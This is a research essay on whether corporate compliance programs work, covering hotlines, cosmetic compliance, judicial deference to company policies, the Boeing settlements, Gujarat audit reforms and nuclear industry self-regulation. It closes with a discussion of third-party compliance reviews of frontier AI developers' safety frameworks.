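The best large-scale evidence in favor of compliance programs is about one part of them, the internal reporting system. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US public companies to have one for accounting concerns. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these systems, on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies.

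Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. If these companies had more problems than others, more lawsuits and fines should have followed. The finding fits better with another explanation: they may have the usual problems but hear about them sooner, so managers can deal with them before they reach a court or a regulator.

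*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), also on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from an earlier draft, based on more than 900 companies. It compares companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, roughly a typical company's distance from the average. The heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. For a company that would otherwise have 25 pending lawsuits, a 3.9% reduction is about one lawsuit.

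The result is more convincing because the most obvious bias would make internal reporting look harmful. Companies with serious problems should have both more internal reports and more lawsuits. Internal reports also create records that plaintiffs can demand in court. Yet companies that used internal reporting heavily had fewer lawsuits. In the draft, they also had no more reports to regulators from outside whistleblowers than light users did.

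Selection is harder to rule out, because well-run companies might have had fewer lawsuits regardless of their hotlines. In the draft, companies that used their hotlines more were older and more profitable, and among the larger companies, those with weaker corporate governance used them less. Companies whose accounts showed more signs of earnings management (adjusting accounting choices to produce a desired profit) also used them less. The hotlines may have prevented the manipulation, or executives who manipulate earnings may have avoided promoting a hotline.

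Fewer lawsuits and fines also don't necessarily mean fewer violations. Over half of the reports (54.9%) concerned human resources, including discrimination and harassment, while 8.1% concerned workplace safety and only 0.7% accounting. A company that learns of harassment early can discipline the harasser or persuade the victim to settle quietly. Either response may prevent a lawsuit, but only discipline is likely to reduce harassment. Every company in the data was a customer of the same vendor, so the study compares heavy with light use of a hotline and cannot show what happens when a company first installs one.

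### Codes of ethics and surveys of employees

Other studies rely on employees' reports of what they would do or what they have seen. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) combined the results of earlier, often contradictory studies of ethics codes. Overall, codes had a positive and statistically significant effect on ethical decisions and behavior, as did enforcement of the code and top management's support for it.

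Some of the studies behind these results measured behavior, but others measured whether people judged an act to be wrong or said they would avoid it. A manager loses nothing by saying on a questionnaire that they would delay a product to repeat a test, but might act differently under pressure to launch.

Surveys of observed misconduct measure workplace behavior more directly. *Compliance & Ethics Programs*, by the research network Ethical Systems, cites a 2012 survey of employees in several Western European countries by the UK's Institute of Business Ethics. Employees at firms with a formal ethics program were aware of less misconduct, felt less pressure to behave unethically, and were more likely to report the misconduct they saw. One would expect training to make people notice more misconduct, so the lower awareness is somewhat encouraging. But the same employees described both the program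 and the misconduct, and people who like their employer may answer favorably about everything.

Recent research has added little evidence on whether compliance programs reduce violations. Haugh and Bedi, in *Valuing Corporate Compliance* (2024), write that earlier attempts to measure what programs are worth to companies largely lacked rigor. Their experiment asked more than 1,600 people to choose between products such as phones, dining tables and credit cards. Participants were willing to pay more when the seller had a strong compliance program, and they valued a phone maker's privacy program more than extra data storage. This gives companies a commercial reason to have a program, or at least to advertise one. But as Haugh and Bedi acknowledge, customers' willingness to pay doesn't measure whether the program works. Participants relied on a description of the program, and a company with a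 cosmetic program could supply the same description.

Soltes observes that managers, like outsiders, struggle to work out what compliance spending achieves. In *Testing Compliance*, Garrett and Mitchell call the resulting mentality "hope-based compliance" and argue that both companies and the authorities that oversee them fall into it.

### What the systematic reviews cover

The largest reviews of research on preventing corporate crime cover what governments do to companies and leave out internal compliance programs. The reviews are still relevant because compliance programs operate alongside laws and penalties, and because they show that research on corporate crime is generally weak.

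Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, identified 265 eligible studies. They sorted the studies by type of intervention: laws, punitive sanctions such as fines, regulatory policies such as inspections, non-punitive actions such as warning letters, and combinations of these. They then divided the studies by whether they examined individuals, companies or geographic areas, and by whether they looked at a single point in time or followed change over time. After this sorting, most averages were based on fewer than ten studies.

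Of the 25 average effects, 16 pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. None of the averages for laws alone or punitive sanctions alone were significant. One average for sanctions on companies, based on five studies, was so imprecise that it was compatible with either a large deterrent effect or a large increase in offending.

The apparent effect of regulatory policy depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a significant deterrent effect of 0.87 standard deviations. That is large by the usual conventions, although the review's summary says that no effect was strong. Eighteen other studies measured correlations and found a slight tendency in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

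Combined interventions did better, with an average correlation with lower offending of 0.11 in six studies of companies and 0.10 in five studies of individuals. Both correlations were statistically significant but small, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending between companies. All of these studies took their measurements at a single point in time, so they have the same selection problem as the research on compliance programs.

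*What Works?*, the follow-up review by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies and reached similar conclusions. Only combined interventions had a consistent and significant deterrent effect on both individuals and companies. Among single interventions, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and not in every type of study. The reviewers recommend combining methods, including consistent inspections and education for the industry.

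The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which catalogs research reviews, rates its confidence in Simpson and colleagues as high and in Schell-Busey and colleagues as low, although largely the same team wrote both. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, the criminologist John Braithwaite's response to the 2016 review, called the reviewers diligent and systematic. Braithwaite expected corporate crime scholars to be surprised by how many useful studies the reviewers had found, but he accepted that the studies were too limited for most of the review's tests.

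In 2014, Simpson and colleagues found that deterrent effects tended to appear in less rigorous studies, those without experimental designs or statistical controls. Older studies also showed stronger effects, perhaps for the same reason. If research on compliance programs follows this pattern too, the modest benefits reported in current studies may be smaller in better-designed ones.

### Which programs go with better conduct

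Differences among programs are probably more informative than the average effect of having one. The evidence is thin, but it points to several features.

**Resources.** In Parker and Nielsen's survey, businesses with more compliance staff scored higher on managing compliance in practice. Neither larger businesses nor those the regulator had investigated had significantly more such staff than others. Investigations therefore seem to have led to more policies and training, but not more staff to run them. The survey covered a single point in time, so it cannot show whether hiring staff improved management or well-managed businesses hired more staff.

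Treviño, Weaver and two co-authors surveyed more than 10,000 employees at six large US companies for *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (1999). Employees responded most to whether the company followed through on its policies, whether leaders took ethics seriously and whether the company treated people fairly, and less to the formal features of the program. Results were worst where employees believed the program existed mainly to protect top management from blame. The study relied on employees' perceptions, and six companies are too few to represent large companies in general.

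Schell-Busey's findings on enforcement and management support fit this pattern. Her best-known example is Enron, whose directors waived parts of the company's ethics code so that the chief financial officer could profit from transactions with the company. She calls it debatable whether the waiver led to the crimes that followed. The waiver does show that a code can do little to restrain senior people when the board will suspend it for them.

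Direct evidence on disciplining executives is scarce. Parker and Nielsen asked whether a business had disciplined any employee, but not how senior the employee was. Even a "no" is ambiguous, since the business may have ignored its breaches or had none.

**Pressure to break the rules.** Sales targets, launch dates and falling profits can all push staff toward violations, and compliance programs may help most where such pressure is strong. A 2014 study of 974 employees by Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues, summarized in Ethical Systems' *The Ethics "Fix"*, found that formal measures such as ethics training and advice hotlines were associated with less deception in organizations with strong informal pressure to break the rules, but added little where the informal culture already supported honesty.

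A program may therefore do the most good at companies with a poor culture, because there is more misconduct to prevent. But these companies may be the least willing to run one properly. The study did not separate sales targets from other kinds of informal pressure, so it cannot show whether adding training or lowering the target works better. McKendall and colleagues found that companies with declining profits had more safety violations, which at least suggests that financial pressure matters.

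**Channels that employees use.** An anonymous channel helps when employees fear retaliation, and it lets a report reach senior managers without passing through a supervisor who is part of the problem. Stubben and Welch compared companies by how many reports came in, how detailed the reports were and how often managers looked at them. Of these measures, they linked a higher number of reports to fewer lawsuits and fines. Their results suggest that a board that sees very few reports should check whether employees know about the hotline and trust it before taking the low number as good news.

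## When is a compliance program only legal cover?

A cosmetic compliance program looks adequate to courts and regulators but does not change conduct. A company can still benefit from one, because judges and prosecutors usually examine a program only after a violation, when the easiest things to see are the code of conduct, the training records and the hotline number.

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that US law encourages companies to use compliance programs as legal cover. A company with a program gets far lighter treatment than one without, but the outward signs of a good program are easy to copy, and courts struggle to tell whether a program worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore copy those signs, keep breaking the law and get a lighter penalty when caught. Companies that already obey the law are also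 worse off, because they have to buy the same expensive program or risk a harsh penalty when an employee eventually breaks a rule.

Krawiec objects that the law rewards compliance programs without good evidence that they deter anyone, though she does not accuse most managers of bad faith. Her doubts about whether programs work now look too strong, since she relied partly on McKendall and colleagues' study of safety violations and wrote before Stubben and Welch's study of hotlines. But her point that a fake program can pass for a real one does not depend on those doubts.

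### From a vague law to a standard template

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how courts come to accept such programs, mainly in employment discrimination law. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, call the process legal endogeneity, meaning that the companies a law regulates end up shaping what the law means. Combined with Krawiec's account, it has five steps:

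1. Legislators pass a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work, but neither it nor the later federal statutes on the subject tell employers which policies or offices to create.
2. Companies and their advisers work out what compliance means. Companies want something that will satisfy a court, while lawyers, consultants and in-house compliance staff gain from demand for their services. Some insiders called the 1991 sentencing guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act."
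3. A standard template spreads. Langevoort (2017), in *Cultures of Compliance*, thinks companies copy each other's programs more from pressure to conform than from evidence. He quotes a compliance officer who said of their own program, "We just don't know if it works."
4. The template becomes the accepted sign of a responsible employer. Lawyers assure clients that it will protect them and then cite it in court. Even employees' lawyers may decide that a company with the right policies is too hard to sue.
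5. Judges, many of whom once led or represented large organizations, start to treat the existence of a policy as evidence that the employer obeyed the law. Their rulings give other companies a reason to adopt the same policy.

The sentencing credit has a similar history. The Sentencing Commission first considered basing fines either on the company's blameworthiness or, much as Becker proposed, on the harm and the probability of detection. It found both approaches unworkable, the second partly because nobody had reliable data on how often the authorities detect offenses. Business groups lobbied hard for incentives to adopt compliance programs instead.

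In employment law, the Supreme Court took some of these steps itself. In two 1998 cases, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, it made an employer's anti-harassment policy and complaint procedure relevant to the employer's liability. In *Kolstad* (1999), it let employers who had made good-faith efforts to comply avoid punitive damages for their managers' discrimination. Krawiec reports that many employers then pointed to their policies and diversity training. Courts often found these inadequate, but sometimes accepted them.

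### How judges treated company policies

Edelman and colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same rulings to test whether employers won more often when judges deferred to company policies. Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of policies, offices and procedures. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge took one of these as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether it worked or despite strong evidence that it didn't.

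Courts may defer even to a flawed policy, as in *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an example Krieger and colleagues give. An employee said her immediate supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy required her to complain to him first and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do."

By 1999, federal trial judges deferred to at least one employer policy or procedure in more than 35% of rulings, up from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% in the mid-1990s. Employers usually won when judges examined a policy and found it adequate, and they did almost as well when judges deferred to a policy without examining it. Krieger and colleagues' estimates imply that an employee with an otherwise even chance of winning at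 least part of a case would have about a 23% chance if the judge examined and approved one policy, and about 25% if the judge deferred to it.

The study cannot show that deference caused these defeats, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might cite the policy as a justification. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. The link between deference and defeat was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favored employees more. It also held when employers asked for a ruling without a trial, a stage at which judges must not draw inferences against the employee.

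Another possible explanation is that the employees' cases were weak. A judge has little reason to examine a policy that the employee's lawyer never challenges, and lawyers with poor evidence may be the least likely to challenge one. The explanation hardly matters to a company deciding how much to spend on its program, because its lawyers can see that employers with unexamined policies tend to win. But the sample ends in 1999 and covers one area of law, so it provides little evidence of how judges today would treat a program meant to prevent fraud or safety violations.

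### Why so few convicted companies get credit

Judges in criminal cases seem much harder to persuade. In thirty years, only 11 of the 2,421 organizations sentenced under the fine guidelines (0.5%) received the sentencing credit. Those guidelines do not cover most environmental offenses, among others. The credit is still rare. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's annual summary, *Sentenced Organizations*, lists no recipients among the 31 organizations sentenced under these guidelines in fiscal year 2024, and the 2025 edition lists one among 36.

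The low figure may mean that few companies have good programs, or that companies with good programs avoid conviction. The Commission does not count deferred prosecution agreements or non-prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors agree not to pursue charges.

Either explanation can produce nearly the same percentage of sentenced companies that get credit for their programs. Suppose 1,000 companies commit offenses. If 200 of them have good programs and prosecutors spare 195 of those, courts sentence the remaining 805 companies and give credit to five, or 0.6%. If only five have good programs and prosecutors spare nobody, courts sentence all 1,000 and give credit to five, or 0.5%.

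Krawiec thinks company size explains much of the figure. Most convicted companies are small, and they often cannot afford a program or cannot get credit for one because senior managers took part in the offense. Large companies generally have programs and can negotiate a settlement in which the program counts in their favor. *During Biden’s Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, likewise finds that leniency agreements tend to go to bigger companies, and that 15% of the Justice Department's agreements with large corporations involve repeat offenders. That share shows that avoiding conviction is poor evidence of a good program, though it is not a reoffending rate, and a multinational has many employees who might commit a crime.

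Grilli and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of organizations sentenced each year had any compliance program until fiscal year 2018, but 58% did in 2021. If sentencing credit remains rare while programs become common among convicted companies, many of those programs presumably don't qualify for it. Some may be cosmetic, but others may be sound programs at companies that lost the credit because a senior executive was involved in the offense.

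Even the 11 organizations that received the credit are not clear successes. None reported its own offense, and seven also received extra culpability points because people with authority took part in the offense or tolerated it. The sentencing records don't describe the programs in enough detail to check whether they deserved the credit.

### Boards keep their distance

Directors can question a compliance program in ways that outsiders cannot, and *Caremark* requires them to have a reporting system. But Delaware courts hold them liable only for failures serious enough to cast doubt on their good faith.

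Armour, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Board Compliance*, used public filings and corporate prosecutions to see whether boards had become more involved in compliance after heavy penalties at companies such as HSBC, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo. They looked for compliance committees, which are board committees that oversee legal compliance, separate from the audit committee that every US public company must have. These committees remained uncommon, and boards were still reluctant to supervise compliance more actively. They point to directors' limited time as one reason, and suggest that common ways of paying directors and executives may encourage them to spend too little on compliance, whose benefits come only in the long run.

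MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Corporate Compliance Programs* notes that Wells Fargo prohibited staff from opening accounts without customers' permission. But the bank also gave branch staff strong financial incentives to sell each customer more products, and many charged customers for products they had not agreed to buy. The bank fired more than 5,000 employees. In 2018 the Federal Reserve restricted the bank's growth, and four directors left the board.

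A board without a compliance committee is not necessarily passive. The audit committee may do the same work, and companies don't have to disclose how they oversee compliance. Having a special committee is also weak evidence of active oversight. Boeing's board created a safety committee in 2019 and kept it throughout the years when, according to prosecutors, the company failed to build an adequate compliance program.

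### Boeing's two agreements

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed to suspend the charge for three years. Two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. As a result, pilot manuals and training materials at US airlines did not mention the software. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which most was compensation to airlines and $243.6 million was a criminal fine.

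This deferred prosecution agreement also required Boeing to strengthen its compliance program. Prosecutors decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor, partly because of improvements it had already made, including the board's safety committee. Instead, Boeing would test its own program, meet prosecutors at least every quarter and send them a report each year. Most companies under settlements with the Department's Fraud Section still report on themselves this way. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section’s 2025 Year in Review*, the section was overseeing programs at 39 of these companies, and only six had independent monitors.

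On January 5, 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement expired, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May, the Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing disputed this, but in July it agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million fine, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December because he objected to how the Department would select the monitor and to the court's limited role.

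In May 2025 the Department gave up on a guilty plea and signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing. Boeing committed about $1.1 billion, made up of the second fine, the $455 million for compliance and safety, and $444.5 million for the victims' families. A compliance consultant hired by Boeing replaced the monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He criticized the agreement for not holding Boeing accountable enough, but concluded that he could not overrule the prosecutors.

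For three years, prosecutors relied heavily on Boeing's reports about its own program, and they announced the breach only after the three years had ended. The additional fine was about 0.3% of Boeing's 2023 revenue. Because no court convicted Boeing, it does not appear in the sentencing statistics, even though prosecutors had judged its program inadequate. Boeing is only one case, and it is well known because the settlement failed. Settlements that improved a company's conduct would attract much less attention. We also can't tell from this case whether a monitor would have done better.

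### Can prosecutors tell the difference?

Defenders of the current system can reply that prosecutors no longer accept a program that exists only on paper. Since 2017, the Justice Department has published the questions its prosecutors should ask. Grilli and colleagues list three main ones: whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice. Under the 2019 version, prosecutors should also ask whether compliance staff have direct access to the board. The Department has hired former compliance officers to help judge the answers. This approach is much stricter than the *Leopold* court's, and a program that sends complaints directly to the accused supervisor should not count as well designed.

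But companies can also read the questions and prepare for them. Langevoort warns that successful companies are good at managing impressions, and that their managers often believe their own myths. An outsider needs to know a company very well to see past this. Prosecutors also assess programs in private negotiations, so researchers cannot easily measure how often those assessments are right. In 2021, the Department cited Boeing's improvements as a reason not to appoint a monitor, but in 2024 it found the company's program deficient.

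A program can also be genuine and still serve mainly to protect the company. Langevoort distinguishes the precautions that would be best for society from those that are best for a company given the penalties it expects. He cites an estimate by Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues that, at current rates of detection, the average penalty for foreign bribery is nine times too low compared with the expected gains. A company facing such low penalties might work hard to catch employees who steal from it while doing little about bribes that win contracts. A prosecutor could find plenty of evidence that its program works, but that evidence would not cover the violations that matter most to the public.

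### When a program adopted for show gains force

Some compliance programs adopted for show may later become real. An officer hired to run an empty department may take the job seriously, and employees may start citing the policy to their managers. A written promise also gives outsiders something to hold the company to, as in the disputes over the wording of AI companies' safety frameworks.

It is unclear how often this happens. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on civil rights law, leaves it to future research to determine when symbolic structures might be effective. Studies that Krieger and colleagues cite suggest that accountability is one of the conditions. Employers that accepted concrete goals for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and had to answer for the results, increased those groups' numbers in management. Diversity training and networking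 programs did little to increase them.

Employees are also unlikely to use a procedure if they can see that it has no power. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), the personnel director told a dismissed employee that the hospital's grievance procedure would be useless. The employee did not use it, and the appeals court counted this against him.

### Signs of cover and signs of substance

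Any company can copy another company's documents, so the best evidence comes from things that are costly to fake.

| What to check | Suggests substance | Suggests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Business decisions | The program has delayed or stopped something profitable | Reviewers object, and managers go ahead anyway |
| Pay | Staff lose bonuses for breaking the rules | Bonuses reward what the policy prohibits, as at Wells Fargo |
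| Discipline | Senior people have lost pay or their jobs | The company punishes only junior staff |
| Complaints | Staff can bypass their manager, and they use the channel | Complaints go to the person accused, or hardly any arrive |
| Testing | Outsiders test the program without warning, and the company fixes what they find | The company tests itself and mostly counts training sessions |
| Access to the board | The head of compliance can speak to directors without the chief executive present | Reports reach the board only through the chief executive |

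None of these signs is conclusive. If Tarn's reviewers approved ten launches in a row, all ten models may have been safe. It would be much stronger evidence of a real program if records showed that Tarn delayed a launch by three weeks because a test was missing, while a rival released its own model. A company that wanted only legal cover would have had little reason to accept that delay.

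## What outside pressure makes internal programs work?

Internal programs work better when someone outside the company can discover a failure and penalize the company for it. Researchers have studied four sources of this pressure: government inspectors, other companies in the same industry, outside auditors, and employees who report what they know to the authorities. The pressure tends to fail when a company controls the people checking it, or when a bad finding has no consequences.

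### Inspectors

The Environmental Protection Agency has a policy of reducing penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. In return, a plant that uses the policy is in effect promising to police itself from then on. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which plants kept such promises among US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

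Plants were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties, perhaps because the promise had already served its purpose once the threat went away. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also less likely to follow through, which is a problem for regulators who hope self-policing will reform the worst companies. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. The study did not assign plants to these conditions at random, so the ones that volunteered without a threat may have had more conscientious managers.

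More frequent inspections don't always reduce violations. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers worked with the state pollution regulator to send retired officials on extra inspections of randomly chosen plants, which raised the average from two visits a year to about four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports in a preliminary analysis that the regulator cited these plants for more violations. But their pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations lower than at other plants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and a penalty.

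### Laws that make companies write their own plans

The closest precedent for SB 53's self-written safety rules is a set of state laws that required factories to write their own plans for reducing toxic pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) calls this approach management-based regulation. The state requires each plant to review its production processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk, but does not tell it which equipment to install or how much pollution to cut.

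Fourteen states adopted such laws, so Bennear could compare plants in those states with plants elsewhere. Plants subject to the laws reduced their toxic releases more and did more to prevent pollution at its source, though the effect was strongest in the early years. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also used differences in when states adopted their programs, and found strong evidence that the programs affected pollution.

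This is encouraging for mandatory safety frameworks, but the plants reported their own pollution data. The working paper of the same title notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Some of the reported improvement may therefore not have been a real drop in pollution.

The plants at least had to report their releases of each chemical to a public inventory, so outsiders could compare the figures from year to year. There is no equivalent count for the risk that a frontier developer creates. But some of the state laws were weaker than SB 53. Massachusetts, for example, required plants to write plans but not to carry them out.

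### Peers

Companies in the same industry often understand each other's operations better than a regulator does, and they suffer when one of them causes a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded with a program called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership.

Responsible Care resembled a set of safety frameworks. According to Coglianese and Nash (2006), its rules on accidents required managers to assess the risks at their plants, write an emergency plan, train employees and tell the surrounding community about the risks and the plan. The program did not require any particular technology or level of performance.

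In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic releases of members and non-members and found that members improved more slowly. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that membership made companies cleaner. It doesn't prove that the program held them back, because companies with worse reputations had more to gain from joining. King and Lenox attribute the result to the lack of sanctions. During the years they studied, a member could ignore the program's codes and keep the benefits of membership.

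The nuclear industry did much better, according to Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry.

INPO had several things that Responsible Care lacked:

- **Its own inspections.** Teams that included experienced staff from other utilities visited each plant, watched people work and graded the plant.
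- **Pressure on chief executives.** INPO told the assembled heads of the utilities how their plants compared, so a poor grade embarrassed an executive in front of people whose opinion mattered.
- **A financial cost.** The industry's insurer took the grades into account when it set premiums.
- **A regulator behind it.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant whose owner ignored INPO's warnings.

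The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator mattered. INPO criticized the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment of the company's management, and the top executives soon left.

Rees's evidence is a detailed history of one industry, with no comparison group, while King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. The Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. Most of the utilities also had the unusual advantage of selling electricity in separate territories, so they could share safety methods without helping a rival take their customers.

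### Auditors

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who reports bad news. Gujarat's pollution audits had this weakness despite strict rules. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit based on three visits. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

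But the plants hired the auditors and bargained over the price. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

For the main part of the Gujarat experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms*, took 473 plants around two cities and randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system for two years. The other half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The reform made four changes:

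1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges visited plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings.
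4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. According to the research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. The reform cut the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

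The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit. The audits appear to have worked better than the extra inspections, although both estimates are imprecise and the difference may be partly due to chance.

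Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors known for leniency would have won business even with back-checks. If the researchers had assigned auditors but paid them too little, the auditors would have kept skipping measurements. And without back-checks, a plant could have paid its assigned auditor on the side for a good report.

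The sample covered small and medium-sized plants in one Indian state, and the researchers themselves raised the money for the audits. But Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to change its rules. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, reports in its press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the regulator now requires random assignment and double-checking. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that the regulator also sets the auditors' fee in advance.

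### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a violation long before an inspector or auditor does, but reporting it outside the company can end their careers. Some US laws therefore provide rewards for reporting. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission has offered similar rewards since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

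Financial rewards seem to encourage people to report fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined large US corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government is a major customer and False Claims Act rewards are common, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

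*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared parts of the country where federal appeals court rulings had made the False Claims Act more or less favorable to whistleblowers. Where the rewards became more attractive, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, a larger share ended in settlements, and the settlements were larger. Critics worry that rewards attract weak claims from people hoping for a payout, but if the extra claims had mostly been worthless, those shares should have fallen.

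These two studies measure how much misconduct comes to light. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) tests whether whistleblower rewards also reduce misconduct. It compares companies for which the new federal rewards raised the risk of being reported with companies that similar state laws already covered. The newly exposed companies became 12–22% less likely to commit accounting fraud. This estimate is less certain than it looks because researchers can't observe undetected fraud, but it suggests that rewarding whistleblowers deters companies from committing fraud.

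A reward set as a share of the penalty is small when the penalty is small. If Tarn's skipped test led to a $1 million fine, a 30% reward would be $300,000. An engineer at Tarn who reported it might have unvested stock worth far more than that and would be risking a career in a small industry. A fixed reward would work better than a percentage wherever the law caps fines at a low level.

### Who would review an AI company?

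Outsiders can't easily tell whether a frontier developer is following its safety framework, because most of the evidence is inside the company. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent party check. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. The reviewer would assess whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. At Tarn, a reviewer should notice that the biological weapons test was missing, but would not judge whether the test would have been any good.

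No existing kind of firm is well suited to reviewing frontier AI companies' compliance. The Big Four accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and handle secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organizations such as METR understand frontier AI but are less skilled at running compliance reviews and handling secrets. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two.

They describe three levels of ambition for a review. In the minimalist version, an accounting firm reads documents such as organization charts and board minutes, and the company announces that a review took place but does not delay any launch for the result. In the comprehensive version, accountants and technical experts also interview staff, examine logs and test systems every 12 months. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. A minimalist review of Tarn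 would probably find a sensible testing policy and nothing wrong. The reviewer would need internal test reports or approval emails to discover the missing test, and only the two more ambitious versions include those.

Vague promises are another obstacle. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking each promise into specific controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. One example is a meeting after every release to confirm that the company's safety case (its structured argument that the model is safe) still holds. The reviewer would then test a random sample. But the company, or a firm it hires, would write the controls and could choose ones that are easy to pass.

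Companies have security reasons to limit what reviewers see. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may also hold back in interviews because they fear retaliation or want to protect the value of their stock.

Under Homewood and colleagues' proposal, the developer chooses and pays the reviewer. They acknowledge that reviewers want to keep large clients, and they recommend choosing one that does not also sell the company consulting or model evaluations. They also expect reviewers to protect their reputations, but that helps only if clients want a reviewer known for accuracy, and the plants in Gujarat wanted leniency.

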